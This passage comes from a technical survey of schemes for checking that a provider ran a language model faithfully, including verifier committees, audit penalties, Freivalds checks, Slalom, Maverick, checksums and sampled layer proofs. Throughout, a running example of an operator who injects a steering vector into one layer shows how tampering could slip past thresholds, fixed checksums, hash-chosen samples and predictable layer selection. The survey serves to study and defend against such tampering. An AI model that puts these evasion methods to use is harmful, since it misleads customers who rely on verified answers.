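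The scheduler records the signed hidden states that pass between blocks, so the verifiers don't need to search for the error and can check all the blocks at the same time. In the running example, the verifiers for the third block take the states that left layer 40, run layers 41 to 60 over the whole text in one prefill pass, and compare the result with the states that the third host signed. If v is large enough to exceed the tolerance, they find a mismatch. The verifiers for the fourth block start from the altered states, as the fourth host did, and find nothing wrong. The error is therefore attributed to the third host's operator.

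Verifiers have an incentive to skip the computation, because if nearly all providers are honest, a verifier who always reports "correct" is nearly always right and uses no GPU time. Wang and colleagues counter this by making each verifier commit to its own hidden state for the last token before it receives the provider's version. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) then requires the verifier to reveal the values at random positions, and a verifier whose values don't match loses part of its deposit. This prevents verifiers from guessing, but not necessarily from copying. The output of the third block is the input to the fourth, so a verifier assigned to the third block could get the values from a cooperating participant in the fourth.

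A careful attacker could evade the comparison because each verifier averages the deviations over the tokens into one score. Suppose noise in an honest run is 1 percent of the size of a typical hidden state, and the operator adds a vector v as large as the hidden state at one token in 1,000. Apart from side effects on later tokens, the average rises only from 1.0 to about 1.1 percent. A verifier that also checked the largest single deviation would easily catch this.

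Wang and colleagues simulated quantisation, early stopping, forged answers and lazy verification, and detected each more than 99.8 percent of the time. They did not test an added vector. Their thresholds wrongly rejected 1.9 percent of honest work. If that rate applied independently to each of the four hosts in the running example, about 7 percent of requests processed honestly by all four would produce at least one false accusation.

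### How many verifiers must be honest

Wang and colleagues assume in some passages that at least one verifier per request is honest, and in others that most verifiers in the network are honest.

The procedure fits the stronger assumption better, because the contract accepts a result when a majority of the assigned verifiers approve it. A lone honest verifier would be outvoted, but it could still win the dispute by submitting a zero-knowledge proof of the error. The promise that one honest verifier is enough therefore depends on such proofs, which Wang and colleagues themselves consider to require too much computation for serving large models at scale.

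The more practical remedy is a second vote with a larger committee. If 80 percent of verifiers are honest and numerical noise is negligible, the formula in the security analysis guarantees a correct outcome 99.9 percent of the time with 39 verifiers. The example payments discourage frivolous appeals. A rejected provider loses 2 units if it accepts the verdict. If it appeals, it ends up with 6 units when it wins and loses 10 when it fails. With a chance w of winning, an appeal pays when

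6w − 10(1 − w) > −2

which means w > 1/2. An honest provider clears that bar if most of the network is honest, and a dishonest one doesn't.

### What the 1 percent counts

Wang and colleagues say the overhead of verification is about 1 percent of inference, but their own measurements are somewhat higher. Qwen2.5-7B took 1,278 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt and generate 128 tokens. The verifiers' pass took 33 milliseconds, or 2.6 percent of that time, and the blockchain steps took another 15, for a total of 3.8 percent. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 0.78 percent, close to the 0.8 percent they report elsewhere for hashing, signatures and the random draw alone.

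More importantly, these figures are shares of elapsed time, not of GPU time. The verifiers run in parallel, so ten of them add little more delay than one but use ten times as much GPU time. When a provider decodes many answers in one batch, replaying an answer takes a tenth to a third of the GPU time used to generate it, as in the previous section. Three verifiers per block would then add 30 to 100 percent to the GPU time.

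The percentage also depends on the request, because a verifier has to process the prompt as well as the answer. If a customer submits a long document and asks for a one-word verdict, the original run is almost all prefill, and each verifier does nearly the same work again.

VeriLLM may well add little delay for someone waiting for an answer, but it takes about as much computation as any other scheme in which several parties replay every request.

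### When cheating loses money

A network can cut that cost by checking only some requests and fining the cheats it catches. Suppose an audit takes place with probability p and always detects cheating. A provider gains g from a successful cheat and pays a penalty S if caught, in which case it gets nothing for the request. Its expected profit from cheating is

(1 − p) g − p S

so cheating loses money when

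p S > (1 − p) g

Suppose a provider saves 0.2 cents per request by running a smaller model. If the network audits one request in 100, the penalty has to exceed 99 times the gain, or 19.8 cents. A deposit of 10 dollars is more than enough, because the provider would lose an average of 10 cents in penalties for every 0.2 cents it saves. It would also have to cheat on thousands of requests to earn anything worthwhile, so an audit would almost certainly catch it.

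Two refinements change the numbers but not the principle. If an audit detects cheating only some of the time, p has to be the probability of an audit multiplied by the chance of detection. If the provider keeps its savings even when caught, the condition becomes pS > g. Yao and colleagues use a version of this for TAO and subtract the false-alarm rate ε from the probability d of catching a cheat:

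S > g / (d − ε)

Honest providers sometimes pay the penalty too, which makes it a weaker deterrent. With d at 5 percent and no false alarms, the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain from cheating. If false alarms affected 1.9 percent of honest requests, it would have to exceed about 32 times the gain, and at a false alarm rate of 5 percent no penalty would be large enough.

Someone also has to check the provider's results. In TAO, a volunteer who proves fraud receives part of the penalty, and Yao and colleagues require this reward to exceed the cost of the challenge. But their condition applies only when the provider has cheated, and a volunteer normally has to pay for a re-run to find that out. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, the reward has to cover about 10,000 re-runs. Volunteers have less reason to check as the penalty deters more fraud, so TAO adds random audits, which users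 fund through their fees.

The result is different for the operator in the running example, where a hospital group asks the model which supplier to choose and the favoured product's manufacturer would pay 50,000 dollars for the recommendation. If audits cover one request in 100, the penalty must exceed 4.95 million dollars to make the attempt unprofitable. Few providers could post a deposit that large. Honest providers would also have reason to refuse, because each request would carry an expected loss of about 940 dollars if audits wrongly rejected even 1.9 percent of honest work.

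Yao and colleagues treat targeted tampering separately and argue that it is unprofitable because finding a change that stays within the thresholds costs far more than the fee for the request. Their formula for the attacker's profit is the fee minus the cost of the attack. It omits the value of the altered answer to the attacker or whoever hired them, which is the entire motive in the hospital example. An attacker who wants to cause harm, or who has taken over someone else's server and risks someone else's deposit, may not care about the penalty.

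Only a high p helps against such an attacker. At p = 1, every request is checked, so cheating never succeeds, however much the attacker stood to gain, provided that the checks can detect the change and the customer waits for the result before acting. Whether this is practical depends mainly on the resources each check uses.

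## Checking matrix products with random vectors

Matrix products account for most of the arithmetic in inference, and a verifier can check a product with far less work than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for doing this in 1977. The verifier needs the weights but not a GPU.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose a layer multiplies a weight matrix W by a matrix X, which has one column per token, and the provider claims that the result is Y. The verifier draws a random row vector r and tests whether

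(rW)X = rY

If Y = WX, then rY = (rW)X for every row vector r. The verifier computes rW first, which gives a single row, so it never multiplies two full matrices.

Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

W = [1 2; 3 4], X = [5 6; 7 8], WX = [19 22; 43 50]

The provider changes the last entry and returns Y = [19 22; 43 51]. If r = (1, 1), then rW = (4, 6) and (rW)X = (62, 72), but rY = (62, 73), so the check fails. If r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 22) and the check passes despite the error, because this r multiplies the second row by zero. Of the four possible vectors of zeros and ones, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

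No error does better than that. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the short argument. Let D = WX − Y, and suppose that D has a nonzero entry D_jk. The check can pass only if entry k of rD is zero:

r_j D_jk + (the sum of r_i D_ik over all i ≠ j) = 0

If r_j is drawn last, the sum in brackets is already fixed, and at most one value of r_j satisfies the equation. If r_j is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and 40 independent rounds reduce this to about one in a trillion.

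Drawing the random numbers from a larger set reduces the number of rounds needed. Let F be a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. If the verifier draws each r_j uniformly from F, the same argument shows that a single round misses an error with probability at most 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in F. For p near 2 billion, this is about one in 2 billion. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the error, so an attacker can't make a change harder to detect by making it smaller.

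### Prefill and decoding

For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the number of multiplications depends on how many tokens the verifier checks together.

| Situation | Computing the product | Fresh check | Check with rW already stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 1,000 tokens | 16.8 billion | 25 million | 8.2 million |
| Decoding, one token | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 8,192 |

Computing rW takes 16.8 million multiplications however many tokens there are. In a 1,000-token prefill, the verifier computes rW once for all the tokens, so the check takes about 670 times fewer multiplications than the product. Decoding processes only one token at a time, so the verifier might as well compute the product itself.

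*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) avoids recomputing rW for each check, since the weights don't change between requests. The verifier draws r once, computes rW, and keeps both. Each later check multiplies rW by the token's input and r by the claimed output, and each of these two products takes 4,096 multiplications.

### Keeping r secret

The stored check is safe only while r stays secret. In the small example, a provider who knows that r = (1, 1) can raise the last entry by 1 and lower the entry above it by 1. The column totals are still 62 and 72, so the check passes. In the larger layer, the provider could choose 4,095 of the 4,096 outputs freely and use the last one to balance the total, as long as the entry in r for that output isn't zero. The verifier must also hide rW, because anyone with the weights can usually work out r from rW.

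Reuse can also leak r through the verifier's verdicts. If r contains only zeros and ones and the provider alters a single output, the verifier accepts when the matching entry of r is 0 and rejects when it is 1. A provider who can keep trying learns the whole vector in 4,096 attempts. In a large field, a failed attempt rules out only a tiny share of the possible vectors. Tramèr and Boneh state that n checks with the same secret raise the error probability at most n-fold. In a field of 2 billion elements, a million checks would raise the bound to about one in 2,000. A second independent vector would lower it to about one in four trillion. It's still sensible to draw a new r after any failed check.

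### Slalom: a trusted processor checks a GPU

Correct products don't guarantee a correct answer. In the running example, the operator adds v after the last product in layer 45, and layer 46 then multiplies the altered hidden states correctly. If the third host truthfully reports the input and output of every product, all the products pass the check. The verifier therefore has to compute each input itself from the previous outputs, by doing the additions, normalisation and other nonlinear steps between the products.

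Slalom gives this job to an enclave, a slow but trusted protected area of an ordinary Intel processor. At each layer, the enclave sends the input to a fast, untrusted GPU in the same machine, checks the returned product against its stored secrets, and applies the nonlinear function. In VGG16, an image network, the nonlinear steps make up only about 1.5 percent of the computation.

The enclave and GPU together ran VGG16 up to 20.3 times as fast as the enclave alone. The gain was only 3.6-fold for MobileNet, which does much less arithmetic per value. Tramèr and Boneh put an unprotected GPU at at least 50 times the speed of the enclave, so checking still reduced the GPU's throughput by more than half. Storing rW instead of the weights cut VGG16's memory use from 550 to 36 megabytes, which fit within the enclave's 128.

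Slalom converts weights and activations to integers so that correct results match exactly. The conversion lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With two secret vectors per layer, a wrong result from the GPU had less than one chance in 22 billion of passing the checks in a 50-layer network.

An enclave like this on the third host would do the additions itself, so the operator couldn't add v there. Assuming he can't break into the enclave, he could only alter the products that the GPU returns, and even a change of one unit would almost certainly fail the check.

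### Maverick: a laptop checks a data centre

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the enclave with the customer's own computer. The server runs the whole model on the customer's prompt and streams back the output of every product with a fixed weight matrix. Qwen3-32B has 257 such products per token. The customer's computer recomputes the steps between them, including attention, to get each product's input, then checks the products. It also confirms that each token had the highest score, or that the server sampled it correctly from a shared seed. A provider therefore can't write a steered answer first and produce clean activations for it afterwards.

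Merbaum and colleagues tested this with servers reached over a 1-gigabit connection.

| Model | Customer's computer | Verified tokens per second | Main data stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Laptop without a separate GPU | About 8 | 1.65 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | Desktop with a 16 GB GPU | About 18 | 31 GB |
| Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | Laptop | 7 to 15 | 3.3 GB |
| Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | Desktop | 24 to 33 | 39 GB |

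The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-32B ran 81 to 270 times faster with a server than on the same computers without one. The baseline is very slow because the model doesn't fit in either computer's memory and has to be read from disk for every token. The absolute speeds are more informative, and they are fast enough for a conversation.

The main overhead is network traffic. The laptop received about 13.8 megabytes for each token of Qwen3-32B, compared with at most 32 bytes for the activation fingerprints discussed earlier. Verification took 8.5 milliseconds. The server also has to send the outputs for the prompt, which would take nearly two minutes for a 1,000-token prompt before the first token of the answer. The desktop avoids most of this traffic for Qwen3-32B by processing the prompt itself and holding 71 of the model's matrices on its GPU.

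These speeds depend on secret vectors that the customer computes in advance and reuses for every request. Merbaum and colleagues criticise Slalom because its reusable secret leaks over repeated queries, but they accept the same kind of reuse in their main tests. Their contribution is a way to draw fresh vectors with less computation.

A vector with only a few nonzero entries is quick to multiply by W, but it leaves most of the outputs unchecked. With 31 nonzero entries among 4,096, the check would miss a single wrong output 99.2 percent of the time. Maverick therefore uses an error-correcting code, which turns the outputs into a longer list where even one wrong output changes at least half of the entries. The chance that 31 random positions in this list all miss the changes is at most one in 2 billion. Including the chance that errors cancel, each round has about a one in a billion chance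 of missing a wrong result.

The encoded weight matrix contains no secrets, so anyone can compute it once and publish it, and anyone can check it by recomputing it. On one processor thread, encoding a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix took 4.7 seconds. Each fresh check then took 0.91 milliseconds, compared with 8.24 milliseconds for the product. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the check took as long as the product. In the Qwen3-32B test, the encoded matrices filled 256 gigabytes of disk space but cut the time to draw new vectors from more than 7 seconds to about 1.5.

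Maverick also requires the server to run an integer version of the model's matrix products and perform the steps between them in a fixed order, so that the customer's replay matches bit for bit. The integer version changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.2 percent. A second mode hides the prompt from the server, but it needs a network round trip for nearly every matrix product and is practical only over very fast links.

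Customers of closed models can't use the method directly because they can't compute rW. A commitment to the weights doesn't solve this. Lim and Yong (2026) note in *Seal, Then Sample* that an auditor needs the weights themselves, authenticated openings of them, or another kind of proof.

### Fixed checksums

Hardware engineers use the same equation to catch faulty chips, but with a fixed vector instead of a random one. This method is called algorithm-based fault tolerance, and Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, credits it to a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham. In its simplest form, every entry of r is 1, so the check compares the sum of each token's outputs with the sum predicted from the weights and inputs. A random fault will probably change the sum of the outputs.

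An attacker can easily make a change that the checksum misses. Suppose the operator in the running example wants to add a vector v to the output of a checked product. He can first subtract v's average from each of its 8,192 entries, so that they add up to zero. If v has no particular relation to the all-ones vector, this typically shortens it by less than 0.01 percent. The adjusted vector should steer the answer about as well as the original, and adding it doesn't change the checksum.

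The method also adds overhead, which *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* measured at about 6 to 13 percent on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Not All Errors Are Equal* points out that checksums add memory accesses to inference, which already spends much of its time waiting for memory. It proposes protecting only selected layers.

The much looser norm bounds described earlier were 99 percent as effective as the checksums at detecting random faults in ordinary layers, which suggests that the checksums also caught mainly large errors. The norm bounds were only 55 percent as effective as the checksums in the routers of a mixture-of-experts model, where a small error can send a token to the wrong expert.

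### Thresholds for rounded arithmetic

Checksums miss small errors mainly because the verifier has to set a threshold that allows for rounding in floating-point arithmetic.

The standard formula for that threshold multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the relative rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, Khosla gives a result of about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16, so the formula is useless for bfloat16, which many models use.

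Khosla instead measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free products on one T4 GPU and set a threshold meant to give one false alarm per million products. In tests on random matrices with artificial errors, the threshold caught 304 of 400 errors caused by flipping a single exponent bit, and none of 600 caused by flipping the lowest bits of a number's significant digits. Khosla also cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which checksums in 32-bit arithmetic failed to flag corruption on 14 of 15 machines with real defects.

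*V-ABFT* (2026) calculates thresholds from the statistics of the matrices being multiplied. Its thresholds are 7 to 20 times the actual rounding error in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and 48 to 158 times in bfloat16. Checking a result before the GPU rounds it to 16 bits lets the test detect errors about 1,000 times smaller, but the check must then be built into the GPU program that computes the product, and a dishonest provider controls that program.

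A random r stops an attacker from cancelling an error exactly, but the check still needs a threshold, and any change that stays below it passes. If rounding shifts the comparison by 0.1 percent of the output's length, a bfloat16 threshold 48 to 158 times higher would allow shifts of about 5 to 16 percent. The small v, at 5 percent, would then pass most of the time. The guarantee of 1/|F| therefore applies only to exact arithmetic, which is why Slalom and Maverick convert the products to integers.

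### Attention

The stored check doesn't work for attention because attention has no fixed weight matrix. It multiplies the current token's query vector by the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses them to average the stored values. All of these numbers depend on the text, so the verifier can't compute rW before the request arrives.

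In prefill, a fresh check still saves work because many queries share the same keys. In decoding, a verifier could in principle keep the product of r and the key matrix up to date, since each new token adds only one row to the matrix. But the server would have to send a score for every earlier token, and the verifier would still have to compute the softmax.

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) uses one checksum to check the whole attention calculation, including the softmax. In a specialised chip, the check adds 5.3 percent to the hardware area and less than 1.9 percent to the energy use. But it is designed for random faults and offers no guarantee against an attacker who knows the checksum.

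In Maverick, the customer's computer calculates attention itself. This work grows with the length of the text, and for Qwen3-32B it made the laptop's processor the bottleneck instead of the network once prompts reached about 2,048 tokens.

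## Committing to every layer and opening a random sample

Maverick's server has to send the customer the output of every product with a weight matrix. A provider can send far less if it commits to all the hidden states and reveals only the ones the verifier asks for. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Before any requests arrive, the provider or a trusted party publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
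2. The provider runs the model, commits to the hidden states between all the layers, and sends that commitment with the answer.
3. The verifier picks some of the layers at random.
4. The provider opens the hidden states that enter and leave each of those layers.
5. The verifier checks the openings, runs each layer on its opened input with the committed weights, and compares the result with the opened output.

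A transition is the step from a layer's input to its output. In the running example, layer 45's transition is false because the committed states leaving that layer contain v, which the real layer would not have added. The other 79 transitions are true, including those of layers 46 to 80, which compute correctly on the altered states.

The verifier also has to check that the first hidden state follows from the prompt and that the chosen token follows from the last hidden state. Without the second check, a provider could return a steered answer but commit to hidden states computed without steering, as it can with activation fingerprints.

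### Why the commitment has to come first

If the provider learned in advance that the verifier would check layers 12, 45 and 63, it could add v after layer 46 instead. Once it has committed to every layer, it can no longer move the change to a different one.

Some protocols save a round of messages by deriving the choice of layers from a hash of the commitment, a technique known as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The provider can't control the hash, but it can keep making slightly different commitments until the hash selects layers that don't include the altered one. Lim and Yong timed this attack on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. At that speed, a check that catches 99.9 percent of false commitments would delay an attacker by an average of 12.5 seconds.

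The sample should be chosen using randomness that the provider cannot predict and that appears only after someone else has recorded the commitment. This can be a fresh number from the verifier or the output of a public random beacon. Lim and Yong warn that the provider regains its advantage if it can register several commitments for one request and choose among them later, pick which past beacon output to use, or open a new session after an unlucky draw. The provider can also refuse to open anything once it sees the challenge, so the verifier needs a rule for refusals. Lim and Yong's software accepts an outside challenge, but whoever deploys it has to build the service that records the commitments.

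### The odds of finding one altered layer

Suppose b of M transitions are false and the verifier checks s of them, chosen at random. The chance of missing every false one is

q = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one false transition this is simply 1 − s/M. If the verifier checks 8 of the 80 transitions in the running example, it catches the operator 10 percent of the time. After k audited answers that all contain v, it has caught him with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which reaches 90 percent at k = 22.

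Those 22 include only tampered answers that the verifier audits. If it audits one answer in 100, the operator can tamper with about 2,300 answers before the chance of catching him reaches 90 percent. If he tampers with only one answer, he escapes 90 percent of the time even when the verifier audits it.

| False transitions out of 80 | Chance of detection with 8 checks | Audited answers needed for 90 percent |
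|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22 |
| 4 | 35% | 6 |
| 16 | 85% | 2 |
| 72 | All but one in 29 billion | 1 |

A provider that substitutes a different model belongs near the bottom of the table because nearly all of its transitions are false. To move to the top, it would have to run 79 of the 80 real layers to make 79 transitions true. Even if it skips just 16 layers, saving about a fifth of the computation, each audit has an 85 percent chance of catching it.

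Lim and Yong point out that a forged state between two honestly computed layers makes the transitions on both sides false, so an attacker who wants only one false transition has to recompute everything after the forgery. The operator in the running example already does this to steer the model, so keeping to one false transition takes no extra work.

More checks improve the odds of detecting tampering, but each one involves a lot of data. The hidden states at one boundary take up 16 megabytes for a 1,000-token text, and one layer's weights take up 1.75 gigabytes. Eight checks could require 262 megabytes of hidden states and, for a verifier without the model, 14 gigabytes of weights. Practical systems therefore open only individual numbers or replace the openings with proofs.

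### A path from the answer back to the prompt

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check one number in each layer. They treat the model as a network in which each number a_j comes from numbers in the layer before:

a_j = φ( Σ w_ij a_i )

Here w_ij are weights and φ is a nonlinear function. The verifier picks a number in the output at random. The provider opens that number, all the numbers that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes the sum, then picks one of the input numbers at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the prompt.

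The check follows a path that visits every layer and ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot change. An earlier idea was to check random numbers anywhere in the model, but two related models often differ little in their early layers, so a check there would usually pass even when the outputs differed.

They compared the cost for Llama-2-7B with that of zkLLM, which proves the whole computation cryptographically.

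| | Path check | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 0.007 per opening | 388.3 seconds |
| Proof size | About 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Verification time | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

The path check is tens of thousands of times faster for the provider, but it's unclear how it covers attention. The activations in the proof amount to one row of 4,096 numbers from each of 192 tables, before compression. Recomputing attention's output requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so one row per table seems too little. The formula above also applies only to sums with fixed weights.

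The formal guarantee covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. It requires that models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations, and that the path check can detect the difference. The chance of missing a substitution is at most the sum of these two conditions' chances of failing. To support the conditions, Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model on 25 texts in one experiment. The two models' weights differ by about 5 percent on average. The measured difference in activations grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

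But the verifier can't measure this difference. Anchuri and colleagues fed both models' activations through the genuine layers and compared the results, which requires an honest run. The verifier has only the provider's numbers and can check only whether each one follows from those before it. In the running example, all the states from layer 45 onward differ from the honest ones, yet every check on layers 46 to 80 passes. The base model would probably still fail the path check, since its weights differ throughout, but the measured distances don't directly show how often it would fail.

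The same problem affects their tests of forged activations. They tried three attacks:

- Gradient descent searched for activations that would produce a chosen output from Llama-2-7B. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged values never came closer than 0.373 to the honest ones.
- A swap attack exchanged the scores of the most and least likely tokens, then adjusted the activations near the start of the model to match. The closest path was 0.031 from the honest values.
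- An inversion attack worked backwards through the layers of a tiny network that classifies irises. None of the forgeries passed in all layers with a tolerance of 0.0001, but about 12 percent passed at 0.01 and 73 percent at 0.1.

In the swap attack, the real layers process the altered activations, so the later local checks should pass however far the activations are from those of an honest run. Detection would depend on checking the step where the alteration enters. The inversion results show how much detection also depends on the tolerance, which a verifier can't set to zero when honest machines round differently.

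Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem, and they explain why one path isn't enough. If a layer holds N numbers and an attacker alters one, a random path passes through the altered number with probability 1/N. The vector v in the running example is spread over all 8,192 numbers, so any path through an altered token at layer 45 includes a changed number, and the check catches it if the change exceeds the tolerance. If the operator put the whole change into one number instead, a single path would find it about once in 8,192 tries, and 100 independent paths would find it 1.2 percent of the time. Steering through a single number would be clumsy, but a few dozen well-chosen numbers might be enough, and a single path would still miss them more than 99 percent of the time.

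### Polynomial commitments

To open one number in a Merkle tree, the provider sends one hash for each level of the tree. With a polynomial commitment, it can send a single short value instead, however many numbers it has committed to.

Suppose the provider wants to commit to the numbers 2, 5 and 10 at positions 1, 2 and 3. It finds a polynomial that passes through them, here f(X) = X² + 1. During an earlier setup, a trusted party chose a secret number τ, published some values derived from it, and destroyed it. From the published values the provider can compute

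C = g^f(τ)

without learning τ. Here g belongs to a mathematical group in which powers are easy to compute but nobody can feasibly work back from g^a to a. C is the commitment.

To open position 2, the provider claims that f(2) = 5. If this is true, f(X) − 5 is zero at X = 2, so it divides evenly by X − 2:

(X² + 1 − 5) / (X − 2) = X + 2

The provider sends π = g^(τ+2). The verifier then needs to check that

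f(τ) − 5 = (τ + 2)(τ − 2)

The verifier checks the equation with a pairing, an operation that lets it compare products of hidden exponents without knowing them. If τ were 7, both sides would be 45, though the real calculation takes place in a very large finite field. Had the provider claimed that f(2) = 6, the division would leave a remainder, so no polynomial would fit. The provider would then have to forge π for a point it doesn't know, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

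Anyone who kept a copy of τ could open any position to any value, so the verifier has to trust the setup. Several parties can run the setup together, which keeps τ secret as long as at least one of them destroys their share.

### TensorCommitments: checking the influential layers

Baser and colleagues use polynomials with several variables, one for each axis of a table of activations. To open the value y at the point (ω₁, …, ω_m), the provider divides by one variable at a time until

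f(X₁, …, X_m) − y = q₁(X₁ − ω₁) + … + q_m(X_m − ω_m)

and sends one short value for each quotient q. This makes the openings longer but the polynomials much quicker to find. For 4,096 numbers, the search took 4.1 seconds with one variable and 0.125 seconds with two. The provider arranges many such commitments in a tree, and a 48-byte root covers them all.

In a test with LLaMA2-13B on an A100, generating 512 tokens took 10.165 seconds. The provider spent another 98.6 milliseconds on the commitments and openings, or 0.97 percent of the generation time. Verification took 12.19 milliseconds, or 0.12 percent, including 8.99 milliseconds to recompute sampled numbers from the weights and their opened inputs. The commitment data was 880 bytes, excluding the activations that the provider opened for the recomputation.

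The percentages are low partly because the inference was slow. At about 50 tokens per second, the GPU was probably serving one request at a time. A server that decoded 32 requests together in roughly the same time would need about 3.2 seconds to prepare their commitments, unless it did so in parallel.

Baser and colleagues noticed that noise in some layers changes the output far more than noise in others, so their verifier favors the more influential layers. They predict a layer's influence from the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly its weight matrix W stretches vectors in different directions. A few very large eigenvalues tend to indicate an influential layer. Choosing layers by a score based on these eigenvalues, weighted by size, covered up to 75 percent more of the attacked layers than other rules with the same budget.

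Anyone can compute the score, so an attacker knows which layers the verifier will ignore. Baser and colleagues therefore use the fixed selection only part of the time and a random one otherwise. They tested this against an attacker who knows the policy.

| How often the verifier uses the fixed selection | Attacks missed | Attacks missed that also changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.82% | 10.62% |
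| Half the time | 35.12% | 5.38% |
| Always | 100% | 3.98% |

The last column counts every attack the attacker tried, including the many that had no effect, so the fixed selection's apparent advantage there is misleading. The operator in the running example can test his changes on his own copy of the model and use only one of the roughly 4 percent that work. Under the fixed selection, the verifier would never check the layer that contains that change. With some random selection, every layer has at least a minimum chance of an audit, as long as the verifier's budget can cover any single layer.

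Baser and colleagues bound the chance of accepting a false run, apart from the negligible chance of breaking the commitment, by

1 − p [ 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ ]

where p is the probability of auditing the altered layer, ρ is the share of its numbers that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is how many of them the verifier samples. Take p = 0.1 for layer 45. If v pushes every number past the tolerance, then ρ = 1 and the verifier catches the operator 10 percent of the time, just as if it had opened the whole layer. If he alters one number in 8,192 and the verifier samples 100, the guaranteed chance of detection drops to about 0.12 percent. If he spreads v so thinly that no number breaches the tolerance, ρ is zero and the bound offers no protection at all. Tampering at only a few tokens lowers ρ as well.

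The measured detection rates are much higher. TensorCommitments caught 96.02 percent of attacks overall, compared with 82.59 percent for TOPLOC. In a separate test of cost-cutting, it detected 90 percent of providers that passed off 4-bit arithmetic as 16-bit (TOPLOC detected 62 percent), 92 percent of those that used simplified weight matrices (73 percent), and 99 percent of those that skipped layers (97 percent). TOPLOC checks only the largest activations in the last layer, and some of the other attacks deliberately left those nearly unchanged, so the overall comparison favours TensorCommitments. The tests used random noise, edited prompts and versions of whole blocks that needed less computation, so they are weak evidence about a chosen vector at one layer. The formula is a better guide to that case.

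### Seal, Then Sample: proofs for the sampled layers

Lim and Yong replace the openings with cryptographic proofs. Each proof shows that a piece of the model, called a chunk, turned its committed input into its committed output using the registered weights. The verifier needs neither the weights nor the hidden states. The check covers every number in the chunk, so confining the change to a single number doesn't help the attacker.

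The provider always proves the chunk next to the prompt and the chunk next to the answer. The second proof ties the last hidden states to the claimed tokens, which are the most likely ones at each step, so a provider can't submit clean states to justify a steered answer.

Like the running example, Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, which Lim and Yong divide into 163 chunks. In their one run at this size, the provider proved the first and last chunks and three random ones. Producing the proof took 1,259 seconds on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, and verifying it took 46.3 seconds. The proof was 4.34 mebibytes.

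Adding v after layer 45 makes one of the 161 other chunks false, and an audit that opens three at random has a 3/161, or 1.9 percent, chance of finding it. Lim and Yong calculate that a 50 percent chance of detection would require 37 independent audits of the same corruption, and a 95 percent chance would require 160. At the measured speed, 160 proofs would take about 56 hours on one machine. Sampling 20 chunks instead of three would raise the chance per audit to 12.4 percent, or to about 66 percent if eight chunks were false.

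Proving time depends mainly on the number of weights and, at least for short texts, barely on text length. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Lim and Yong therefore combine several requests in one proof. Proving twelve requests together took 181.9 seconds, 6.5 times faster than proving them separately. But all twelve share one random draw of layers. If the draw misses a tampered layer, it misses that layer in every answer, so the verifier has only one chance to catch an operator who tampers with the same layer in all twelve.

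Because the provider has already committed to all the boundaries, the verifier can later request proofs of more chunks, up to all of them. This is the protocol's most useful feature for rare, important answers. The hospital group in the running example could demand proofs of every chunk for the one supplier recommendation it is about to follow, if it is prepared to wait. Proving seven of TinyLlama's 47 chunks took 22 percent of the time needed for all 47.

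The proofs apply to an integer version of the model. For TinyLlama, the integer and floating-point versions had the same most likely token at about 85 percent of more than 334,000 positions in a test text. A provider that served floating-point answers would therefore often fail honest audits, so customers would have to accept the integer model's answers. The proofs also allow some approximation in the normalisation steps, and Lim and Yong have not shown that every permitted value leads to the same tokens.

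### IMMACULATE: auditing a few requests in full

Many companies would refuse to reveal any weights or serve an integer model. For these companies, *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing a few requests from beginning to end and leaving the rest unchecked. The company first commits to a full-precision version of its model. The server then runs its usual software and, for each request, commits to the scores (logits) behind every discrete choice, such as which token to generate.

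An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and later asks the company to prove some of them. The proof measures the distances between the committed scores and those of the full-precision model, which has to follow the same choices, as in a replay, to keep the two runs from diverging. Rounding in an honest run keeps these distances small, lower precision spreads them out, and a different model shifts them further. The proof can come from cryptography or from trusted hardware.

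The prototype, built on vLLM, reduced throughput by about 1 percent. The proofs themselves take much more computation per request, but the company needs only a few thousand of them, however many customers it serves. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and an audit of a dishonest answer exposes it only 1 percent of the time. The number of audits needed for a 95 percent chance of detection is

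N = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

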